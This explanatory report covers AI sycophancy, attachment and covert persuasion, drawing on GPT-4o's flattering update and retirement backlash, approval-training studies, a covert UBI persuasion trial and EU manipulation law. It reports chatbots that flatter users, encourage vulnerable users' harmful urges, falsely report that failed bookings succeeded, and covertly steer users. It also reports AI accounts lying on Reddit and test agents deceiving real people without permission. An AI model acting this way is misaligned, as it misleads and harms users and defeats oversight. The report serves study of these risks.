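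On 2 December, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for Character.ai, with an offer of more than $32 million. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that the company was formed in November and is backed by Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. The sale includes the brand, the apps and the AI models, along with users' accounts, characters and chat histories, except those of users under 18. A court still has to approve the sale, at a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

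Character.AI presents the transfer as a benefit to users, who will keep their characters and conversations, and it probably is one for anyone attached to a character. But it also puts the character they are attached to under the control of an owner they never chose. The character would keep its name, manner and shared history with the user, but the new owner could give it new instructions, such as to recommend products or discourage goodbyes. Nothing suggests that Smirks and Pangs plans to do this, and Character.AI says in its announcement that the buyer is committed to high safety and privacy standards.

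Users may have little say in the transfer. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the buyer's original, lower offer depended on moving the chats without asking users again. Forty-two state attorneys general opposed the sale, and *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports their claim that the company had promised never to sell users' data. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a chatbot posing as a therapist, which told testers that anything they shared "stays just between you and me", though it had no way to keep that promise.

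The price was also low for access to so many relationships. The attorneys general count more than 21 million American accounts, of which 2.1 million belong to minors. For the other 19 million or so, $32 million comes to about $1.70 per account, including the brand and the models. The price was low partly because the business had failed and many accounts are presumably inactive. Still, the buyer would get millions of people's chat histories and the characters they already know.

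## GPT-4o: training on approval, and the users who objected to losing it

A chatbot can become charming without anyone planning it, because developers train it partly on human approval, and people tend to approve of replies that please them. The best-documented case is GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 to August 2025. Within four months in 2025, OpenAI withdrew one version because it flattered people too much, then removed the model altogether and brought it back because some users were so upset to lose it.

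### How a small preference grows

Suppose a woman shows a chatbot her plan to leave her job and open a bakery. One reply praises her courage, and another points out that her plan leaves out the rent. When the developer asks many people to compare replies like these, 52% prefer the flattering one and 48% the candid one.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, a reward signal scores them, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. In a simplified version, each round multiplies the odds of a flattering reply by 52 ÷ 48, or about 1.08:

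odds after n rounds = starting odds × (52 ÷ 48)ⁿ

A model that starts out flattering people half the time will do so 69% of the time after 10 rounds of training, 92% after 30 and 98% after 50. By then nearly everyone gets flattery, including the roughly half of people who preferred candour.

Real developers combine several signals and limit how far a model can drift from its starting point. A modest change in the weights of those signals can turn a fairly candid model into one that usually flatters people. Suppose a second signal, for accuracy, favours the candid reply by 53 to 47. If both signals have equal weight, the model flatters people 12% of the time after 50 rounds. If the developer halves the weight of the accuracy signal, it flatters them 73% of the time.

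### The April 2025 update

Something similar seems to have happened at OpenAI. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

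The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it also changed memory and the training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment, and its posts include no data that would let outsiders verify it.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard behaviour tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the pre-release checks tested for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well.

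The trial with users was unlikely to catch the problem. It relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it measured much the same thing training had rewarded. A flattering model might well pass such a test more easily than a candid one.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that many users suspected a deliberate attempt to keep them engaged. OpenAI says the flattery was accidental, which is plausible because a company that keeps choosing the version users like best can produce a flattering model without intending to.

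OpenAI promised to treat problems like this as grounds for blocking a release, and to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The second promise may help less than it seems to, because someone who has become attached to a flattering model could stay satisfied with it for years.

### Models that learned whom to flatter

Six months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had studied training on approval in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, on ratings from simulated users played by other language models. In one set-up, users told a chatbot therapist about urges such as taking drugs or stealing, and some gave it a thumbs-up for encouraging them to act on these urges. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from cues in their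 background and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

In another set-up, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to rate the chatbot badly when it mentioned the problem, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through. Williams and colleagues then used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The lying stopped, but the chatbot began steering users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

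This supports the earlier worry that training may remove only the manipulation that a classifier can detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the changes too. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse on those tests than the original.

A follow-up from November 2026 suggests that such targeting depends on what the model can tell about its users. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained another small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, on the emotional reactions of simulated users. They varied the share of these users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then gave the model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The forum had judged half of the posters at fault.

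Before this training, the model sided with 34% of the at-fault posters. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers among training users raised that figure by 3 to 4 points. The model couldn't easily distinguish the users who wanted validation from those who didn't, so it became more likely to side with everyone. Asking for honesty hardly helped. In the versions trained with validation-seekers making up at least a quarter of users, the rate of siding with at-fault posters rose by 13 points for those who made no request and by 11 points for those who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong.

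The trained model was still about as good at distinguishing people who were at fault from people who weren't, but it sided with both groups more often. When the researchers gave the model each user's goal during training, it behaved much more like the model in the 2024 experiments. It sided with nearly all the validation-seekers, whether or not they were at fault, and less often with most other users.

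Assistants that remember past conversations know a lot about their users, so training them on approval might lead them to target particular users rather than flatter everyone. Neither study can establish this, because both used small models and simulated users. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence that it does so broadly. Zhang and colleagues also found some evidence outside the laboratory, in six publicly released models that other developers had trained for empathy. Five of them were more likely than the models they were built from to side with people who were at fault and had asked for honesty, although they differed from those models in other ways too.

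### What flattery does to people's judgment

Experiments suggest that flattering advice can harm people's judgment while raising their opinion of the adviser. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Those who got sycophantic replies became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained a chatbot on those ratings would be rewarding replies that made people less willing to repair their relationships.

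*Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating the effects of charm from those of argument. Across three experiments with 3,285 people, short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's political views more extreme and more certain, yet people considered the chatbot unbiased. The researchers attributed the change in views to the one-sided facts the chatbot presented, and they attributed people's enjoyment to being validated.

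This agrees with the British persuasion experiments, in which information seemed to matter more than warmth. Charm may still help persuasion indirectly by bringing people back, as with Hruschka and Appel's receptive chatbot.

### How many people grow attached

In 2025, Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week trial of ChatGPT with 981 people, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But the researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so lonely people may simply have used it more. The voice versions at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with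 text, but this advantage shrank at high levels of use.

Participants who trusted the chatbot more also tended to become more dependent on it. The trial didn't test whether dependent users were easier to persuade.

Nobody outside OpenAI can say how common strong attachment is among ChatGPT's users. In August 2025, Altman said that "way under" 1% of users had "unhealthy" relationships with the chatbot (Fortune, 2025). Two months later, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment. If the share were the same among the 1.2 billion weekly users OpenAI reported in September 2026, that would be about 1.8 million people.

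That estimate is very uncertain because it comes from the company's own analysis of messages, and automated systems that look for rare signs can easily miss cases or raise false alarms. It also probably measures open displays of attachment better than trust or deference, since someone who relies on ChatGPT's judgment for every decision may never write anything affectionate to it.

On the day it published the estimate, OpenAI added a section on real-world relationships to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the section discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

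### Losing GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and began removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Users protested at once. The next day, Altman promised on Reddit to bring the model back for Plus subscribers (Willison 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). It returned for all paying users on 12 August, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. On 15 August, the company made GPT-5 warmer, adding small touches such as "Good question", and said its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy.

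Some of the protesters had lost a tool they used for work, while others wrote as if someone had died. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning. Altman wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technologies.

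He also promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed GPT-4o again, but users got about two weeks. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said newer models now had the improvements people had asked for and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This figure probably understates the model's appeal, because only paying users could choose it. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users could be several hundred thousand people.

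Some business and education customers kept access to GPT-4o in custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Outside developers can still build products on it, but OpenAI plans to end that access on 14 January 2027.

### Exploited users, or satisfied customers?

One reading of the protests is that OpenAI had trained a model to please people, and that the users it pleased most could no longer judge whether it was good for them. In an August 2025 post that Willison quotes, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. By the time of the final retirement, the company faced eight lawsuits alleging that the model's overly affirming replies had contributed to suicides and mental health crises, according to OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health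 Harms* (2026). Even if these allegations are true, they concern the worst outcomes and not the typical protester.

The other reading is that people valued the product and objected when the company took it away. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts on X from nine days in August 2025. In about 27% of the posts, users expressed an emotional bond with the model, and in 13% they described depending on it for practical purposes such as work. Lai argues that the loss of choice turned private complaints into a collective protest about users' rights.

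*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) followed the campaign until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust, emotional support or the continuity of the relationship; 31% cited the model's style or the quality of its replies; and 29% cited users' rights. A post could have two reasons. Emotional and practical reasons were often hard to separate. Of the posts that cited personalised help or a history of working together, 63% also cited trust or the relationship.

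These posts come from a few thousand people who chose to campaign in public. They can't settle the question, because someone misled by flattery might give the same reasons as a satisfied customer.

Some campaigners said that the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested that claim and rejected it. It suggests that the campaign was driven by grief rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. But people can reasonably miss a model's familiar manner even if its replacement scores just as well for empathy, and their grief doesn't show that the model harmed them.

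How people fare after losing the model would be better evidence. OpenAI could have withdrawn GPT-4o from a randomly chosen half of its remaining users, and from the other half three months later. If the first group saw more of their friends, made better decisions and were glad of the change, that would suggest exploitation. If they were worse off and still wanted the model back, they were probably right about its value.

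Researchers could also test whether people still like a reply after learning what it left out. The woman with the bakery plan may like the flattering reply until she learns that it ignored the rent. Researchers could show former GPT-4o users unlabeled replies from GPT-4o and a newer model, ask which they prefer, and then tell them what each reply left out. If the users still preferred GPT-4o's replies, it would be hard to argue that they had been fooled.

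Private chats would show whether GPT-4o had encouraged anyone to campaign for it. Such encouragement would be much closer to manipulation than anything in the public posts. The two readings may also each be true of different people. In the simulated therapy sessions, the model treated 98% of users well, so average satisfaction would not have shown how it treated the other 2%. Any test of GPT-4o would need to examine its most attached users separately.

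The protests show that people who are fond of a model will act to keep it. Thousands campaigned, and some said they had cancelled their subscriptions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. OpenAI reversed its decision within a day. This doesn't show that GPT-4o could have changed users' minds about anything else.

The campaign also influenced later models. OpenAI says feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. User approval can therefore make models more likeable through product decisions as well as training, which may be one reason Kirk and colleagues found models becoming warmer each year.

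### Agents that act for their users

Approval may be an even worse guide when an assistant does more than talk. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI introduced dots, agents that keep working between conversations through the apps their users connect. In late October, it began letting some dots text their users first. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026), the company opened dots to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December, and the agents can send email and make purchases.

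Someone who asks a chatbot which pension to choose can read its argument before acting, but someone who lets an agent choose may see only a friendly message saying that everything is in order. In the ticket-booking experiment, the model learned to lie in this situation because users rated what it told them and couldn't see what it had done. An agent that can spend its user's money also needs much less persuasive skill than a chatbot, since the user only has to trust it enough not to check.

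## Eight weeks of covert persuasion in everyday use

Someone who trusts an assistant enough to let it spend their money might also take its opinions more seriously. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built an assistant for everyday use to test whether it could quietly shift people's political views. In November 2026 they published *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, a study of 3,160 registered voters, about three quarters of them in California, who used the assistant over the summer.

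The assistant worked much like ChatGPT, with web search, voice and a phone app. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model, unless users switched to Claude Sonnet 5. People who already used another assistant could import a summary of their preferences, so the new one had some information about them from the start. For the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to do tasks with it, such as planning trips, to get them used to it.

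### One or two sentences at a time

In the fifth week, the researchers randomly divided participants into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a version that covertly argued against their view on universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional government payment to everyone. The other two groups, of 1,106 and 632 people, used a version with no such aim. In the final survey, the group of 632 also had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI with a separate chatbot, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

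The covert instructions limited the assistant to a sentence or two of persuasion, at most once per conversation, and required it to leave out UBI if no natural opening came up. For example, if a supporter of UBI asked for help with her budget after losing shifts at work, the assistant would help, then might add that some people want to pay everyone a basic income, though this would probably mean higher taxes. Another model checked each mention, and the system deleted closing paragraphs that seemed forced.

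Velez and colleagues chose UBI because they wanted a subject on which people would be easy to persuade. Few Americans have firm views on it, politicians in both parties have backed similar ideas, and it is relevant to everyday conversations about jobs and money. AI companies might also have a reason to promote UBI, since it is one proposed response to unemployment caused by AI, and Altman chairs a non-profit that has studied it.

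### A tenth of the effect of one conversation

The table compares each kind of persuasion with no persuasion. The first three rows show movement towards the side that the chatbot argued for.

| Outcome | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to UBI (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Attitude to UBI (points on a five-point scale) | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for paying every adult $1,500 a month, yes or no (pp) | 1 | 21 |
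| Impression that the chatbot was trying to persuade (SD) | 0.13 | 1.55 |
| Impression that the chatbot was biased (SD) | 0.12 | 1.28 |

The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero, with a margin of error from 0 to 0.07 SD. On the yes-or-no question, the effect could be anything from a loss of 1.6 pp to a gain of 3.7 pp. The researchers asked about UBI every week and found no clear sign that the effect was building up. This counts against the idea that a slight slant must add up to a large change if repeated for long enough, although eight weeks is short compared with the years that someone might use an assistant.

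The open conversation moved people from the same sample by 21 percentage points, so these participants weren't unusually stubborn. The shift fits laboratory results in which Hackenburg and colleagues found AI more persuasive than champion debaters.

The comparison favors the open conversation, because participants rated UBI again immediately afterward, whereas a covert mention might have been weeks old by the time of the survey. In one of the British experiments, about two fifths of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If the open conversation's effect faded at the same rate, it would still be about 0.14 SD after a month, four times the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion. The researchers had planned a follow-up survey a month later, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

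### Rare mentions and weak mentions

The 0.034 SD figure is an intent-to-treat effect, the average effect of being assigned to a treatment, including on people who never received it. A new medicine could have a small intent-to-treat effect because it hardly works or because most patients never take it. Both kinds of cause seem to have contributed to the small effect in this trial.

Participants in the covert group had about 65 conversations each, of which about two mentioned UBI. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the subject. The researchers then changed the platform for everyone, adding a daily economics story and suggestions on the home page for conversations about money and the economy. By the end, 60% of the group had encountered the subject. At the earlier pace, reaching that many people would have taken another 11 weeks.

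A mention didn't guarantee an argument, because the assistant sometimes hedged, especially when its job was to oppose UBI. Among people who answered the final survey, being in the covert group raised the share who had heard the assistant argue its side at least once by 51 percentage points. If covert persuasion affected only those people, dividing the average effect by that share gives the effect on them:

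0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

This is about twice the intent-to-treat effect, but only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Rare exposure therefore accounts for a factor of about two in the roughly tenfold gap between covert and open persuasion, and weak persuasion among the people reached accounts for a factor of about five. Velez and colleagues emphasise how seldom persuasive conversations occur in everyday use, which is fair if one counts only long conversations about UBI. But getting the assistant to mention UBI to everyone would still have left most of the gap.

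The mentions were weak partly because they were short. The sentences that named UBI totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. The effect may also have faded before the survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening to mention UBI in the day before the survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD, twice the overall figure, though these people may differ from the rest in other ways.

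Hearing arguments more often didn't seem to make them more persuasive. The researchers used each participant's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how often the assistant would have a chance to make an argument. The third of participants with the most predicted chances went on to hear more than twice as many arguments as the third with the fewest, but their views changed no more. But an effect this small is hard to measure, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from repetition.

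### When people had to discuss the subject

A side experiment in July suggests that the hidden aim was not the main obstacle to persuasion. Before the UBI trial began, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the same assistant. It covertly argued to some of them that social media is good for mental health, and gave the rest a balanced account of the benefits and harms. The slanted version shifted views by 0.168 SD compared with the balanced one. Three weeks later the difference was still 0.10 SD, but after nine weeks it was too small to detect.

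That is five times the average effect of the covert UBI campaign, and more than twice the estimate for the people that campaign reached. Everyone discussed the subject, so rare exposure could not reduce the effect. The assistant could also argue throughout the conversation and was instructed to steer web searches towards favourable evidence.

But the two experiments differ in more than exposure. They covered different subjects, the social media experiment was not preregistered, and its control group heard about harms as well as benefits. Some of the 0.168 SD difference may therefore come from the balanced version making people more worried about social media. A better comparison would randomly assign people to three versions of the UBI assistant: one that mentions UBI once in passing, one that mentions it in passing every week, and one that discusses it at length whenever the subject comes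 up.

### What familiarity added

The trial also bears on whether people give more weight to an assistant they know. Average trust in the new assistant rose only slightly during the first four weeks, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. The covert persuasion moved people who already trusted the assistant by 0.060 SD and others by 0.021 SD. One would expect a difference in this direction if trust makes people easier to persuade, but this one could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38).

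The trial also can't show whether the open conversation would have worked better if the familiar assistant had conducted it, because a separate chatbot did. Before the trial, the researchers tested open persuasion about UBI on 1,000 other people, who were using the chatbot for the first time. DeepSeek moved them by 0.56 SD and Claude by 0.82 SD, more than the 0.36 SD in the trial. These results show that a chatbot can persuade people without familiarity, but not that familiarity weakens persuasion, because the two samples came from different places.

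The researchers did not try to make people fond of the assistant, so the trial is stronger evidence about habit than about charisma. Someone who has confided in an AI companion for two years may react quite differently to its remarks about the economy.

Compared with the control group, participants exposed to the covert campaign were slightly more likely to think that the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, each by about 0.14 points on a five-point scale. But they trusted it just as much and sent about as many messages during the trial, though the researchers were paying everyone to hold at least ten conversations a week. A company with rivals could lose customers by covertly persuading them, but the users who stayed would apparently not be much warier.

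As Velez and colleagues suggest, outsiders who regularly ask a chatbot the same questions should be able to detect a slant in the answers it gives every user. But this assistant argued against whatever each participant already believed, so an auditor with a blank profile might see nothing unusual.

### Subjects that come up every day

The trial probably overstates what covert persuasion could do on a heated political subject. UBI was an easy subject, and the researchers paid people to keep chatting and altered the home page to create openings for persuasion. Only 0.04% of conversations on the platform were about abortion, and 0.3% were about immigration. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that in late September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 asked for a voting recommendation.

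A determined company could go further than the researchers did by training the model to persuade instead of just adding an instruction, allowing more than one mention per conversation, or slanting answers towards one party across many subjects. Each change would make the campaign easier to detect, but users might not notice right away.

The shortage of openings for persuasion also matters much less outside politics. On the researchers' platform, everyday questions about money and work made up 4.5% of conversations, about 100 times the share for abortion. Someone who asks which vacuum cleaner to buy has already raised the subject, wants a recommendation and probably has no strong opinion. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) reports that Microsoft, Google and Amazon had brought advertising into their AI products, and that OpenAI announced in January that it would test advertisements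 in ChatGPT. Users can see an advertisement beside an answer, but a covert preference inside the answer would be much closer to what Velez and colleagues tested, with the difference that these users would have asked for a recommendation.

Work and companionship offer even more openings for persuasion. The analysts who sided with Claude Code on 86% of their technical choices saw its recommendations at every stage of the task. Companion apps get an opening whenever a user says goodbye, and can bring up almost any subject before then. The covert trial's most important finding, that the subject seldom arises, doesn't apply to these uses. Its other finding, that a passing remark does little, may still apply, but nobody has run a comparable trial on purchases or personal decisions.

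Companies can also create openings for persuasion by having a chatbot change the subject. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations, including some about baseball and sinus treatments. The episode showed how quickly a widely used chatbot can begin promoting a political claim. It is poor evidence of covert persuasion, since the off-topic claims were easy to notice and nobody seems to have measured whether users believed them.

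### Looking for AI persuasion in elections

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for effects of AI persuasion after the US midterm elections of November 2026 and found no sign of them in politics or on social media. One might expect to see such effects by now if AI can out-persuade experts.

Tadepalli's first piece of evidence is that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, with about 90% of the money coming from Republicans. If the advertisements had changed many minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

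This is weak evidence about conversational AI. Viewers watch AI-generated advertisements without replying, while the largest effects in experiments came from conversations. Polls also go wrong for many reasons, and a four-point error in the other direction could easily hide a one-point gain for Republicans. Measuring the effect would require comparing similar voters who did and didn't see the advertisements.

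Chatbots that text voters resemble the experiments more closely. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes one used by Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, who called himself "personally pretty against AI" but wanted voters to feel heard. Such systems can hold thousands of conversations a day. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that some people in the campaign texting business expect a revolution, while others doubt that AI can rescue a limited and annoying medium.

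The figures from one campaign that Tadepalli cites support the doubters. Only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot, and 10% to 20% of those chatted for an hour or more. A campaign that texted a million people and got the same response would have 1,700 to 3,400 long conversations. If these were as effective as the open conversation about UBI, they would change about 350 to 700 minds. That could decide a very close race, but most candidates would need far more.

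Simon had made a similar argument in September, before the covert trial's results came out. He thinks persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention. The cost estimates he cites fit this view. Zhongren Chen and colleagues estimated that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter when the expense of reaching people is included, compared with about $100 for traditional methods. That saving is useful for a campaign, but much smaller than the price of running a chatbot would suggest.

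Simon's argument applies better to campaigns than to assistants, because a campaign's chatbot has to win strangers' attention. An assistant already has its users' attention, in some cases for hours a week, but needs an occasion to bring up the election. The covert trial suggests that finding one is also a serious problem, but a company could avoid it by choosing a subject its users already ask about.

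### Bots that were caught, and bots that weren't

Foreign influence operations offer little evidence of mass persuasion by AI, even though the people who run them have few scruples. Tadepalli notes that OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models covered five, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread. Many used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else did. More recently, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be free to sell its chips to China, but Tadepalli doubts that they changed anyone's mind.

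Investigators are more likely to catch clumsy operations than skilful ones, so these examples may make AI persuasion look less effective than it is. The five operations also date from the first reports in 2024, when models were much weaker. But an operation that persuaded large numbers of people would be hard to hide completely, and its operators would presumably have rivals eager to expose it.

Linch describes an experiment in which covert AI persuasion did seem to work outside a laboratory. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue with it. The accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of users for changing minds. They also lied freely, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. Linch considers the experiment unethical but thinks the lying made it more realistic, since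 real manipulators would lie too.

The forum did not have the usual shortage of attention or openings for persuasion, because its members had picked the subject, asked for counterarguments and agreed to say when one convinced them. The result therefore fits with the covert UBI trial. AI can persuade people who have come to argue, but it has much less effect on people who came for something else.

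In everyday use, effects of the size that Velez and colleagues measured would be nearly impossible to detect without a control group. If every assistant in the country had shifted opinion on UBI by 1 percentage point over the summer, no pollster would have noticed. The lack of visible effects is good evidence against the most dramatic form of Altman's "superhuman persuasion", but it is little evidence either way about small, steady influence.

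### Advisers people depend on

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that the main danger would come from people relying on AI advisers that have proved more capable than anyone else, rather than from anything like a debate. Such an adviser could tell a lie among hundreds of useful answers, and the sources that seemed to confirm it might all trace back to the same AI. Users would have no particular reason to question the lie more than any other answer.

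The covert trial tested a mild version of this. The assistant slipped its case for or against UBI into otherwise helpful replies, and the surrounding replies did little to make it convincing. However, participants had known the assistant for only a few weeks and trusted it moderately. They also had their own opinions about UBI and didn't need the assistant's view to get anything done. A person deciding whether to accept a medical treatment has to believe someone, and may trust no other source as much as the assistant. Jones and colleagues' experiments with consistently wrong assistants suggest that people in that position follow bad advice until something reveals the mistake.

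AI agents may also approach people first. OpenAI's dots can already text their users unprompted, and an incident last summer involved people who weren't users. In its *Incident Report*, AISI disclosed that during a routine cybersecurity test, with some safety filters turned off, agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. Some used fake identities to deceive people, according to ABC News' *AI models used fake identities to trick humans in cyberattack* (2026). The attempts failed, and Willison (2026) quotes the institute's technical report as saying that, to its knowledge, they did no harm in the real world.

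The incident makes the covert trial less reassuring in one respect. The trial's assistant could persuade only when its user happened to raise a suitable subject, whereas an agent with internet access can choose whom to contact and what to talk about. The incident isn't evidence of charisma, though, because nobody in it had grown fond of an AI.

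## Laws and company thresholds for manipulation

Several laws and company policies now explicitly mention manipulation or set limits on AI companions. They differ greatly in what they require someone to show, as a hypothetical case illustrates.

Suppose that Milo, the companion who resisted goodbyes, now never lies, never sulks when his user goes to bed, and tells her that he is an AI. He is also warm, remembers everything and is always available. After six months she talks to him for two hours every evening, sees less of her friends and asks his opinion before most decisions. Then he starts recommending a sleep supplement, a meditation course and a more expensive subscription. He describes each one accurately and mentions that his maker earns a commission. She spends about €60 a month on these things, and would have ignored the same recommendations from a stranger.

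This is persuasive charisma in a fairly pure form. Whether it is also manipulation depends on whether she still weighs what he recommends.

| Rule | What someone has to show | Who decides | Where the case against Milo fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | A manipulative or deceptive technique distorted behaviour and caused significant harm, or probably would | National regulators and courts | Both the technique and the harm are doubtful |
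| EU code of practice | The risk of large-scale manipulation is acceptable | The model's developer, overseen by the European Commission | It covers the underlying model, not the app |
| Google DeepMind's threshold | A model could change beliefs and behaviour enough to cause severe harm | Google DeepMind | The harm is too small |
| California's companion law | A notice, a crisis protocol or a protection for minors is missing | Courts, when injured users sue | He complies |
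| New York's companion law | A notice or a crisis protocol is missing | Courts, when the attorney general sues | He complies |

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025, and since that August companies that break it have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The German regulator's guide, Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, lists four conditions for the ban on manipulation, all of which must hold:

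1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The aim or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour.
4. This causes them significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The second condition is the first serious obstacle to applying the ban to Milo. The law firm Freshfields gives examples from the European Commission's guidelines on the ban. A chatbot that imitates a relative's voice is deceptive, and a system that plays background sounds to make people anxious may be purposefully manipulative, but Milo does neither of these things. The guidelines also allow "lawful persuasion", which Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) describes as persuasion that is transparent and respects people's autonomy. Milo's maker would say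 that he persuades people in this way.

Whether the ban covers Milo would depend largely on how he became so charming. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the ban can apply even when nobody intended to manipulate, while Freshfields reports that incidental manipulation may fall outside it. The two statements are compatible if "purposefully" describes what a technique objectively does rather than what its designer intended. But purposeful and incidental manipulation are hard to tell apart in a model that learned to please people from their ratings, as GPT-4o did. The best evidence would come from inside the company. If it had trained Milo on which conversations led to purchases, a regulator could argue that his warmth was a sales technique.

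The Act's third condition is that the technique appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision and led them to one they would not otherwise have made. Testing this requires an estimate of what users would have done without the technique. Suppose Milo's maker gave 10,000 new users the warm Milo and another 10,000 a neutral version that made the same recommendations just as accurately. If 12% of the first group and 8% of the second bought the supplement, warmth would account for about 400 of the first group's 1,200 purchases.

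That would be good evidence about the group, and the Act covers effects on groups. But it wouldn't identify the 400 people, so a single customer would struggle to show that she was one of them. It also wouldn't show that warmth had impaired anyone's judgment, since some people may just have paid more attention to a companion they liked. Only the company could easily run the experiment.

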